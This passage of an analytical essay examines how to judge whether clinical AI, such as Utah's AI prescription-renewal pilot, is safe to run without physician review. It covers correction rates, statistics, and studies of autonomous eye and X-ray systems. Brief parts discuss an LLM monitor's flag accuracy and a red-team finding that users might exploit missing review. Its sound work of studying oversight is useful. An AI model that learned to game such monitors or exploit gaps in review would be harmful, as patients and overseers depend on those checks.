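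Patient groups can differ in the same way. Joyce and colleagues cite analyses of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When trained on skewed historical data, this software may underestimate the risk in non-white patients, which leads to fewer alerts and later treatment. A correction rate would be a poor way to detect this, since clinicians can't override an alert that never appears. Joyce and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat such bias as a risk to patient safety, not only as a technical problem.

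Breaking the results into small groups creates false alarms too. If the true correction rate were 3% for each of 190 drugs, and clinicians reviewed 20 renewals of each, about four drugs would show a rate of 15% or more by chance. A high rate in a small group is a reason to review more of those cases before drawing a conclusion. Naming the high-risk drugs and patients in advance also prevents anyone from choosing the groups after seeing the results.

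### How much 250 cases can show

If clinicians correct 8 of 250 recommendations, the observed rate is 3.2%, but another 250 patients might have produced 4 corrections or 13. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. The Wilson interval works well for small percentages. For an observed rate *r* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

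[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Corrections | Cases reviewed | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 250 | 3.2% | 1.6% to 6.2% |
| 6 | 250 | 2.4% | 1.1% to 5.1% |
| 5 | 250 | 2.0% | 0.9% to 4.6% |
| 32 | 1,000 | 3.2% | 2.3% to 4.5% |

Eight corrections in 250 cases, a rate of 3.2%, therefore do not show that the true rate is under 5%. To pass this test with 250 cases, a company needs 5 corrections or fewer. With 1,000 cases, an observed rate of 3.2% is enough.

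Utah's pass marks for Legion's psychiatric renewals are also less strict than they look. They allow 4 disagreements in the first 250 requests (1.6%), which is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.0%, and 9 in the next 1,000 (0.9%), which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.7%.

Taking the nearly 600 completed renewals as the denominator, the interval for the 13 disputed Doctronic renewals that raised a safety concern is roughly 1.3% to 3.7%. This is good evidence that such disagreements occur in fewer than 5% of renewals, but also that they occur in more than 1%.

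These intervals account only for chance. They do not account for errors that reviewers missed, or for differences between earlier and later patients.

### When no serious error has appeared

A pilot may finish without a single serious error, and the company may be tempted to report a rate of zero. The rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that one case is free of serious error is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent cases all are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

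(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be 1.2%, and with none in 1,000 it could be 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no serious errors, or about 47,000 if one has a serious error. A case counts as free of serious errors only if the recommendation was actually safe. If reviewers catch only half of the serious errors, 250 cases without a serious correction are compatible with a rate of 2.4%.

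Thirty thousand cases is a lot for a pilot, but at two minutes each, one physician could review them in 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. A national service could collect that many cases quickly, but at Doctronic's pace so far it would take nearly 40 years.

The first 250 patients in Utah are also spread across about 190 drugs. If each patient renews one drug, the average is 1.3 renewals per drug. Even if patients were equally likely to need each drug, about 50 drugs would have no renewals, and real demand is much less even. By the end of the second phase, after 1,250 patients, the average would be between six and seven. If seven renewals of a drug had no serious errors, its true rate of serious errors could still be 35%.

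This treats the 190 drugs as separate problems, which is slightly unfair to the company. The AI presumably handles two cholesterol drugs in much the same way, so evidence about one is partly evidence about the other. But a good record with vitamin D provides little reassurance about the blood thinner apixaban. If the first phase instead covers 250 requests in each group of medicines, as Nonalgorithmic reports, and finds no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 1.2% within each group.

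Later sampling is unlikely to catch rare, serious errors quickly. Suppose a service renews 2,000 prescriptions a month, an auditor checks a random 5% of them, and the AI makes a serious error once in 10,000 renewals. One such error would occur about every five months. The auditor would check 100 renewals a month and come across an error about once every 100 months, or a little over eight years. By then the AI would have made about 20. At Doctronic's recent volume, Utah's planned monthly sample of 5–10% would be between three and seven renewals.

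### Choosing the reliability target first

An AI with a poor overall record may still be very reliable in some cases, if there is a way to identify them beforehand. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, propose a method for AI models that give each patient a risk score. Clinicians first set a minimum positive predictive value (the share of the AI's positive results that are right) and a minimum negative predictive value (the share of its negative results that are right).

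The method then searches past cases with known answers for an upper cutoff above which the AI's positive results meet their target, and a lower cutoff below which its negative results meet theirs. The AI can act alone in these two "safe zones", and cases in the "gray zone" between them go to a clinician.

Kim and colleagues call this safety-aware ROC analysis. An ordinary ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of diseased patients a model detects against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, as the cutoff changes. The curve is usually summarized by the area under it (AUC), which equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

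One study compared two FDA-cleared products for reading mammograms, using 1,000 past cases. The first product had the better AUC, 0.928 against 0.882. But when the target was 100%, meaning no missed cancers among the mammograms cleared, the first product could clear only 167 and the second 290. With targets below 95%, the first product left less work for radiologists.

The reversal happens because meeting a strict target depends on the model's worst mistakes. If a model gives even one cancer a very low score, it cannot clear any mammogram that scores higher, however well it ranks the rest. The AUC averages over all cases, so one such mistake barely changes it. A correction rate is an average too, so it can also hide such a mistake.

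The study gives some support to the view that human correction can make good AI worse. Radiologists were least accurate on the mammograms that the AI was most confident were clear, because they often flagged healthy patients as suspicious. If they had been reviewing the AI's results at the strictest setting, every correction they made on those mammograms would have been a mistake.

But the record in that zone is perfect partly because the researchers set the cutoff after seeing which patients had cancer. Even if the cutoff had come from other data, finding no missed cancers among 290 cleared mammograms would, by the rule of three, be consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 1%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that cutoffs near 100% depend on very few cases and may be unstable.

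About 40% of the mammograms showed cancer, according to *Clinical AI Safety Beyond Accuracy*, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. Positive and negative predictive values both depend on how common the disease is, so a hospital would need to set its cutoffs using data from its own patients.

With this method, clinicians can also account for severity by assigning a value to each outcome, such as a missed cancer or an unnecessary recall, instead of choosing targets directly. The analysis then identifies the cutoffs with the best total value. When Kim and colleagues treated a missed cancer as unacceptable, the best policy for the first product was to clear no mammograms. Anyone who wants an AI to clear patients on its own therefore has to accept some risk of a missed cancer and decide how large that risk can be.

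Kim and colleagues leave large language models to future work. A renewal system may have no single risk score to divide into zones, but a company could still set a reliability target for each group of drugs before collecting data. This would at least prevent the company from measuring a rate of 3% and then deciding that it was good enough.

### Disengagement rates for self-driving cars

Until April 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often the automated driving disengaged. A disengagement meant that the technology had failed or that the test driver had to take control for safety, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles for 2018 and presented its falling rate as a sign of progress.

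California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they included routine and precautionary takeovers, so a cautious test driver could make a good car look bad. Companies had an interest in this conclusion, and the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that outside commenters had asked for the change, partly to avoid burdensome reporting.

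The rate could also make a bad car look good. A test driver who failed to notice a dangerous manoeuvre would not take over, and a company could lower its rate by testing on easier roads. The rate also counted every disengagement equally, so a driver taking over to be polite counted the same as a system shutting down shortly before a crash. In October 2021, for example, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. Tiny rounding errors had caused the software to miscalculate the car's location.

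Companies must now report total miles, system failures that make a test driver take over, hard braking during testing, and any time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a human has to move it. Hard braking means that, on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph, the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Sensors can record this even if the test driver notices nothing wrong. A medical equivalent might be emergency visits or abnormal blood tests in the weeks after a renewal.

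Every company must now report crashes to the state. Under the old rules, a company with a permit for commercial service did not have to send the state crash or disengagement reports, although it still reported crashes to the federal government.

The new rules also require 50,000 miles with a test driver before an ordinary car can operate without one. By the rule of three, even driving that distance without a serious failure would show only that such failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles, a little more than the average American driver covers in a year. The DMV also asks each company to describe its safety case, including the standards it followed and how its evidence supports the claim that the car is safe.

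## What changes when the reviewer steps back

The fourth premise is that results measured under supervision will hold without it. A correction rate depends on the AI, its reviewers and the mix of cases, and all three can change once clinicians stop approving each recommendation. Most immediately, errors that reviewers would have corrected now reach patients.

With review, a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all recommendations are errors that reach patients, where *e* is the AI error rate and *d* is the detection rate. Without review, the share is *e*. In the earlier example, with a correction rate of 4% and a false correction rate of 1%, these are the errors that reach patients in 1,000 recommendations:

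| | Reviewers catch 90% of errors | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With review | 3 | 31 | 94 |
| Without review | 34 | 61 | 125 |

Dropping review adds about 31 errors in every column, because reviewers were catching that many. This is a point in the developer's favour. A correction rate sets an upper limit on how many more errors would reach patients if review stopped, even though it can't show how many errors an AI makes. Patients would also avoid the nine or ten needless changes that reviewers make. The limit holds only while the AI, the patients and the drugs stay the same.

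### Fewer corrections to learn from

Corrections also show where a system is failing. In Utah, the early reviews led officials to remove a drug and clarify the rules for others. In the pilot's last phase, physicians will read only 5–10% of renewals, so they will make at most a tenth as many corrections. A fault that affects one drug could then go unnoticed for much longer.

The drop in corrections may come sooner than the signed agreement suggests. Under the agreement, physicians check every second-phase renewal after the renewal takes effect, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of them. If so, nine tenths of the corrections would disappear as soon as case-by-case review ended.

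### Updates, new drugs and practised users

The developer can change the AI after clinicians have measured its correction rate. After the Utah reviewers found many escalations overly cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications. This could spare many patients a needless wait, but the effect on safety depends on which requests the AI starts to approve.

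Per 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals and escalated 280 requests. The first physician disputed 65 of the renewals, or 9%. Suppose the company retunes the AI to approve 80 of the escalated requests. If reviewers thought all 80 had been escalated needlessly, physicians would dispute 65 of 800 renewals, or 8%. If the 80 were chosen at random, about 55 would be cases that physicians wanted to see, and disputes would rise to 120 of 800, or 15%. A real adjustment would probably fall between these, but the 9% measured before the change would no longer describe the system.

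The agreement also provides for regular updates. According to the attached proposal, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, clinical outcomes will be used to train the AI further, and the company will update its guidelines and safety settings as medical evidence changes. The agreement does not appear to require physicians to resume approving each renewal after an update. Although many updates will be improvements, and freezing the software would leave its existing faults in place, an update can also introduce a new fault that fewer physicians would be in a position to notice.

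The list of drugs may also grow. Doctronic left all injectable drugs off its first list for safety reasons, but its other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add some, including diabetes drugs, once the system is "proven safe and effective". A good record with tablets would be little evidence that the AI asks the right questions about an injection.

State officials have so far been more inclined to tighten the list. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, along with similar drugs. It also proposed asking patients on certain blood thinners screening questions before each refill and sending the request to a physician if there is any sign of bleeding. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal at the time, which shows that even a closely watched pilot can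 need changes like these.

More companies are also getting involved. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on. Each company needs its own evidence, because a hospital can learn almost nothing about one company's AI from a low correction rate for another's.

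Patients change too. Those who try a new service first may be healthier or more comfortable with technology than those who come later, and according to the May memorandum, an unknown self-selection bias makes the pilot's safety hard to judge. Repeat users may also learn which answers lead to approval and which lead to a delay, and Pavelle described repeat use as "off the charts".

The outside red-team exercise raised the risk that some people may deliberately exploit the lack of physician review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. This conclusion is reassuring about today's typical users, but less informative about a later period, when more people have learned how the system responds and no physician reads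 their answers before the prescription goes out.

### Errors over several steps

Correction rates usually count single decisions, but an AI that manages a patient's care makes many decisions in a row. If each decision has a 97% chance of being right, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, the chance that ten decisions are all right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. For twenty decisions, it is about 54%.

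Independence is a fairly pessimistic assumption. As many as 97% of ten-step tasks could be entirely right if the errors all fall in the same few patients, compared with 70% if no two errors fall in the same task. Real errors tend to cluster. An AI that misses in January that a patient is overdue for a kidney test will probably miss it again in April, so errors affect fewer patients but affect them repeatedly. The Utah Medical Licensing Board raised this concern about renewals, warning that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

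The assumption that errors are never repaired can also fail, since new test results may lead the AI to revise its plan. Some errors may be harmless, while others may be so serious that repairing them the next day is too late.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, examined such sequences by replaying 300 cases in stages. The cases were 96 heart patients at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 at a US hospital, and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. At each stage, an AI system saw only the evidence available by then and decided on tests, treatment and whether the patient could go home. None of its decisions affected a real patient.

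Three raters with clinical backgrounds, from a pool of ten, scored every decision in 300 of the resulting sequences for potential harm. A senior physician settled the widest disagreements. Among the Chinese hospital sequences that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figures were 76.2% for the US hospital and 39.6% for the teaching cases. The strongest system, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its Chinese hospital sequences, but 35.2% of those included a potentially unsafe decision. The most common fault was omitting something urgent, which reviewers could easily miss if they read only what the AI proposes.

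These results also suggest that errors cluster. At the Chinese hospital, 23% to 29% of decisions were potentially unsafe, depending on the stage. If these decisions were independent, roughly 69% of sequences would include at least one potentially unsafe decision. Even if every sequence with a wrong final diagnosis had included one, the observed share would be only about 65%, though the margin of error is wide.

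Chen and colleagues then tested what happens after an error. They stopped each of 150 sequences at the first error an AI judge had identified and let the same system continue with different kinds of feedback. A bare rejection stated only that the system's decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider. A full correction explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it.

| Feedback after the first error | Error resolved at the next stage | New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
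|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Full correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Without feedback, about three quarters of the errors remained at the next stage. If a quarter of errors are repaired without feedback, the 74% in the ten-step example rises only to about 79%. Rejection alone worked almost no better than no feedback. In a real hospital, a rejection would at least stop the order, but the AI would probably repeat the mistake. A correction log counts a rejection and a full correction equally, so the correction rate does not show how much the clinicians contributed.

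Full corrections usually fixed the original error, but new problems followed them 10.5 percentage points more often than they followed rejections (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). One likely reason is that the AI keeps following advice after the facts have changed. For example, if a physician tells it on Monday to start a blood thinner and a test on Tuesday shows internal bleeding, it may continue the drug because it still treats Monday's instruction as settled. The raters found that claims unsupported by the latest evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a full correction, compared with 13% after a rejection.

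This experiment has weaknesses. An AI wrote the corrections, and the raters considered only 72% of them clinically valid. The raters confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases, although the pattern was similar in those 84. They also often disagreed about harm. Most of the systems were small open models, well behind the best available. The exact percentages may therefore not carry over to a commercial product, but the results give good reason to doubt that a clinician can correct an AI once and then leave it to finish the task.

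### When a model moves or its patients change

The same study shows how much a model's performance can vary between hospitals. An AI judge rated the final diagnoses of three open models on both hospitals' records, and these are the shares it found acceptable:

| Model | Chinese hospital | US hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.4% | 34.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 76.0% | 40.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

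The models' ranking reversed between the two sets of records, so a hospital that chose the best model on the first set would have had the worst on the second. Chen and colleagues compared the models on old records, not in deployment. They matched the mix of diagnoses, but the two sets differed in language, record format and patients, and the judge may have been stricter with one set.

An older kind of model, which the health record software company Epic sold to US hospitals to predict sepsis, performed worse in real use than Epic had reported. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.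 The hospital switched it off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the patients and the model was raising spurious alerts, according to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

Spurious alerts interrupt clinicians, so somebody is likely to complain about them. A renewal system that becomes too lenient doesn't annoy people in this way, because patients get their tablets faster and fewer requests reach physicians, so the first sign of trouble may be a patient in hospital.

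### The checks that remain

Utah officials can reply that an unsupervised renewal still has safeguards. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that the AI must escalate complex or conflicting cases, that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician, and that patients must see a physician at regular intervals.

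Some evidence suggests that escalation works. In the scaled-up Utah results, the first reviewers thought about 258 of every 1,000 requests needed a physician, and the AI had escalated 193 of them, or 75%. The escalated share is 90% if only the renewals that neither physician approved count as missed. But the missed cases are the ones that matter once review ends, and the reviewers may have overlooked others. Escalation also relies on the same AI whose judgement is in question. If a patient forgets to mention a supplement, the AI will have no reason to refuse the renewal or escalate it.

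Doctronic's proposal adds an automated check, in which a language model reviews every patient conversation. The trajectory study gives some indication of how well such a check might work. Its AI judge rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the human raters. Combined with the published agreement statistic, these figures imply that the judge flagged about 72% of the decisions that the raters considered unsafe, and that about two thirds of its flags were false alarms. A stronger model might do better, but this one had an advantage because Chen and colleagues gave it the patient's final diagnosis.

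Drug Topics notes that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril and the AI can't. But pharmacists may not do this for a routine renewal, and Doctronic's own proposal describes them as overburdened. A pharmacist who sees only what the pharmacy has dispensed also may not know that a kidney test is overdue. The agreement doesn't make pharmacists' requests for a physician a benchmark until the second phase, so the first phase need not produce figures on them.

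Later visits can catch problems that nobody could see at renewal. The signed agreement allows only a "limited number" of refills without a visit but does not state the number. The May memorandum is more specific for riskier drugs. For certain blood thinners, it proposes a first supply of 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that. A visit at day 90 could catch a gradual decline in kidney function, but it would be too late for a patient who bled in the second week. The agreement excuses the AI from keeping a medical record for the patient, so the physician at that visit may have little information.

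Several imperfect checks can work well together if they catch different errors. Three checks that each catch half of the errors would let through one error in eight if they worked independently. If they all depended on the same incomplete patient history, they could all miss the same errors and let through half. No published figures show which case is closer to the truth in Utah.

Case-by-case review can't supply those figures, because a physician stops the errors she notices before a pharmacist sees them. The second phase could, if physicians do check every renewal afterwards. For each renewal a physician later judges unsafe, the company could record whether a pharmacist had queried it, whether the patient had asked for help, and whether the automated monitor had flagged it. The share that at least one of them caught would be a direct estimate of how much protection remains.

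## The standard an unsupervised system should meet

Suppose a company knows its AI's true error rate, how serious the errors are, and how many of them the remaining checks would catch. Premise 5 is that this level of safety is good enough for the AI to act alone. Whether this is true depends on what the AI has to match, and changing that standard can change the answer for the same system.

### Three possible standards

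A fixed ceiling sets the highest error rate that a regulator or hospital will accept, such as 3% of renewals. This is the easiest standard to apply, because a developer can test an AI against it without measuring any clinicians. But a ceiling can do harm if it is chosen without considering how often clinicians err. If they err in 6% of cases, a 3% ceiling excludes an AI that errs in only 4%. The same ceiling allows an AI that makes nearly three times as many mistakes as clinicians if their error rate is 1%.

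Another standard requires the AI to do no worse than clinicians working alone. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) propose a similar standard for British radiology, under which any AI that reports X-rays alone must be non-inferior to the profession's standards for human reporting. Non-inferior means no worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and smaller margins require larger studies. If the AI and the clinicians both err in 3% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, a conventional study needs about 4,600 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority.

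The standard could also require the AI to perform as well as clinicians who use it. Patients in a pilot with case-by-case review already get care from clinicians assisted by the AI, and they lose it when review ends.

In this invented example, a company tests its AI on 1,000 renewals in each of three groups of drugs, and the regulator's ceiling is 30 errors per 1,000:

| | Blood pressure drugs | Cholesterol drugs | Blood thinners |
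|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI alone | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Errors by clinicians alone | 15 | 60 | 50 |
| Errors left when clinicians review the AI | 12 | 50 | 15 |
| Is the AI under the ceiling? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it no worse than clinicians alone? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it no worse than clinicians reviewing it? | No | Yes | No |

For cholesterol drugs, the AI exceeds the ceiling even though it makes fewer errors than either alternative. For blood thinners, it makes half as many errors as clinicians alone, but ending review would add 10 errors per 1,000. A state with plenty of physicians might reasonably keep review, while a county with none might accept the additional errors.

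A correction rate helps with only one of these comparisons, the one between the AI alone and the AI with review, because it limits how far apart the two can be. It doesn't show how the AI compares with a ceiling or with clinicians working alone.

US regulators have not settled on a standard for medical devices that use generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested assessing their competence in a way loosely modelled on how physicians are trained and evaluated, though such an assessment would still need a pass mark. The FDA asked for comments on the paper, which is not guidance for manufacturers, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026).

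### An eye test that no doctor reads

Regulators have already authorised some AI systems to work without a human reader. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, the first in the United States was IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in April 2018. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether there is more than mild disease. If there is, the patient should see an eye specialist.

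*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs that the AI analysed, after four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took separate stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, along with scans that show swelling. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images. The developers locked the software before the trial began and discussed the performance targets with the FDA.

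The results cover the 819 people who had both an AI result and a complete grading:

| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| AI detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| AI did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the device's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detected) was 87.2%, against a target of 85%. Its specificity (the share of disease-free patients it cleared) was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target.

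The device therefore missed about 13% of the people with disease and wrongly flagged about 9% of those without it. Overall, it misclassified 90 of the 819 people, or 11%, but this figure would be different in an ordinary clinic because the researchers had recruited extra high-risk patients. All three rates are well above 5%, so an AI does not need an error rate below 5% to work alone.

The case for the device depended on how its accuracy was measured and how narrow its task was. The reading centre judged the patients from its own images, so nobody had to infer the AI's accuracy from whether a doctor had accepted its answer. The AI checked for one disease and made one decision about referral. It can therefore miss other problems that an eye doctor looking for retinopathy may notice. It did not flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

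The software also gave no result for 33 of 852 people because it classified their image quality as insufficient, and 10 of those 33 had the disease. Withholding a result protects such patients only if someone then arranges a proper examination.

Finally, both kinds of mistake had a follow-up path. An eye specialist examines everyone the AI flags before any treatment, so a false alarm usually means only an extra visit. Professional guidelines recommend annual checks for people with no or mild disease, which gives a missed case another chance to be caught, although the same software might miss it again. Most missed cases were less severe, and the AI detected all 16 cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. By contrast, a patient whose blood thinner is wrongly renewed takes it without any comparable follow-up.

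The device also compared well with existing care. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. As a rough illustration, if 50 of 100 people with the disease attend and their ophthalmologists detect 73% of cases, 37 people get a diagnosis. If all 100 had their eyes photographed in primary care, the device would flag about 87, but if only half of those then saw a specialist, about 44 would reach one. Much of the benefit therefore depends on whether the people flagged by the device go on to see a specialist.

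### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays on its own only when it is highly confident that they are normal, and sends the rest to a radiologist. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) tested it on stored X-rays from Finnish primary care. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues) tested a commercial tool, which AuntMinnie identifies as ChestLink, on X-rays from four Danish hospitals.

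| | Finland | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays analysed | 9,579 | 1,529 |
| Sensitivity for abnormal X-rays | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Normal X-rays correctly cleared | 1,692 | 120 |
| Share of all normal X-rays | 36.4% | 28.0% |
| Share of all X-rays | 17.7% | 7.8% |
| Abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared | 9 | 10 |
| Errors among cleared X-rays | 0.5% | 7.7% |

The error rate in the Danish figures also depends heavily on the denominator. The AI wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, which gives a sensitivity of 99.1%. But it cleared only 130 X-rays, so 7.7% of the reports it would have issued alone were wrong. Most of these errors were probably minor. Only one of the ten X-rays was critical, with a faint sign of pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

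Hospital radiologists' reports on the same Danish patients identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. The AI's rates were higher, but the radiologists had to report on every X-ray, while the AI could decline to report on any it found doubtful. It declined more than 91% of all the X-rays, including most of the normal ones.

The Finnish error rate is lower partly because the researchers used a weaker reference standard. The original radiologists had reported abnormalities in 156 of the 1,701 X-rays that the AI cleared, or 9.2%. Two radiologists who co-wrote the paper reviewed these X-rays and judged the findings insignificant in 147. Many probably were, since they included healed rib fractures. But nobody re-read the images that the AI and the original radiologist had both considered normal, so the review could only improve the AI's result, as in Utah. Counting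 all 156 as errors would give a sensitivity of 96.9%. Oxipit also took part in the study.

Oxipit's ChestLink has a European Class IIb certificate for autonomous use, according to BriefGlance's *Sectra Acquires Oxipit to Boost Autonomous AI in Radiology*. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* reports that Oxipit tests ChestLink on a new site's own X-rays and then evaluates it in use before letting it run alone there. ChestLink can't report alone in the UK, where the law requires a human to sign the report.

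Some opponents of autonomous medical AI accept this use. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) argues that medicine needs "AI teammates, not AI doctors", but accepts autonomy for low-risk, high-volume sorting and gives ChestLink as the example. The clinician who ordered the X-ray remains responsible for the patient. Nash and colleagues point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan after a normal X-ray.

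### The argument that human correction makes good AI worse

Supporters of autonomous AI have a stronger argument than a low correction rate. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay in *JAMA* (August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that physician review can lower the quality of care. They write that where AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it is also likely to be better than physicians and AI together. They think AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease, and they expect autonomous systems to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

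Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their main evidence, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Working together improved results when people did better than the AI, but when the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone. In one comparison, GPT-4 had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it scored 76%, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

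The essay's first explanation is that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, a tendency strongest among experts. Its second is that physicians who rely on AI may lose skill, as studies suggest has happened to some who perform colonoscopies. Automation bias, by contrast, leads people to accept an algorithm's advice even when it is wrong.

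Much of the other evidence compares AI with physicians working alone. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In a study of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay also cites the K Health and Cedars-Sinai study. A small insulin trial is more relevant to autonomy because it involved real treatment. A voice-based AI adjusted patients' doses, and they reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

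#### When review adds more errors than it removes

Review reduces error only if clinicians repair more recommendations than they spoil. Suppose that every correction of a wrong recommendation makes it right, and every change to a sound one makes it wrong. With AI error rate *e*, detection rate *d* and false correction rate *f*, review helps when:

*e*·*d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

The two sides are equal when *e* = *f*/(*d* + *f*). If the AI's error rate is below this break-even point, review adds more errors than it removes:

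| | Reviewers change 1% of sound recommendations | Reviewers change 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 50% of errors | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| Reviewers catch 25% of errors | 3.8% | 10.7% |

The essay's claim is therefore quite plausible for an accurate AI with poor reviewers. But the formula does not include the physicians' accuracy when working alone, so an AI could outperform every physician and still benefit from their review if they catch a reasonable share of its errors and rarely change its good advice. Many needless changes are also harmless. If only one false correction in ten makes the plan wrong, the 2.0% in the table falls to 0.2%.

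The word "consistently" also matters, because participants in the heart-sound trial lowered accuracy by nine percentage points while the AI was working well but raised it by 58 points once the AI was wrong every time.

The essay's argument is also hard to combine with the argument from a low correction rate. If clinicians change only 3% of an AI's recommendations, they can make at most 3% of them worse. The gap between 92% and 76% was possible only because physicians' final answers often differed from GPT-4's. For a system that clinicians rarely correct, the better argument against review is that it takes time and delays treatment.

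#### Interests and objections

Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, and Baker-Butler is his research assistant, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. These interests are a good reason to check which studies the essay leaves out, though they don't make its argument wrong.

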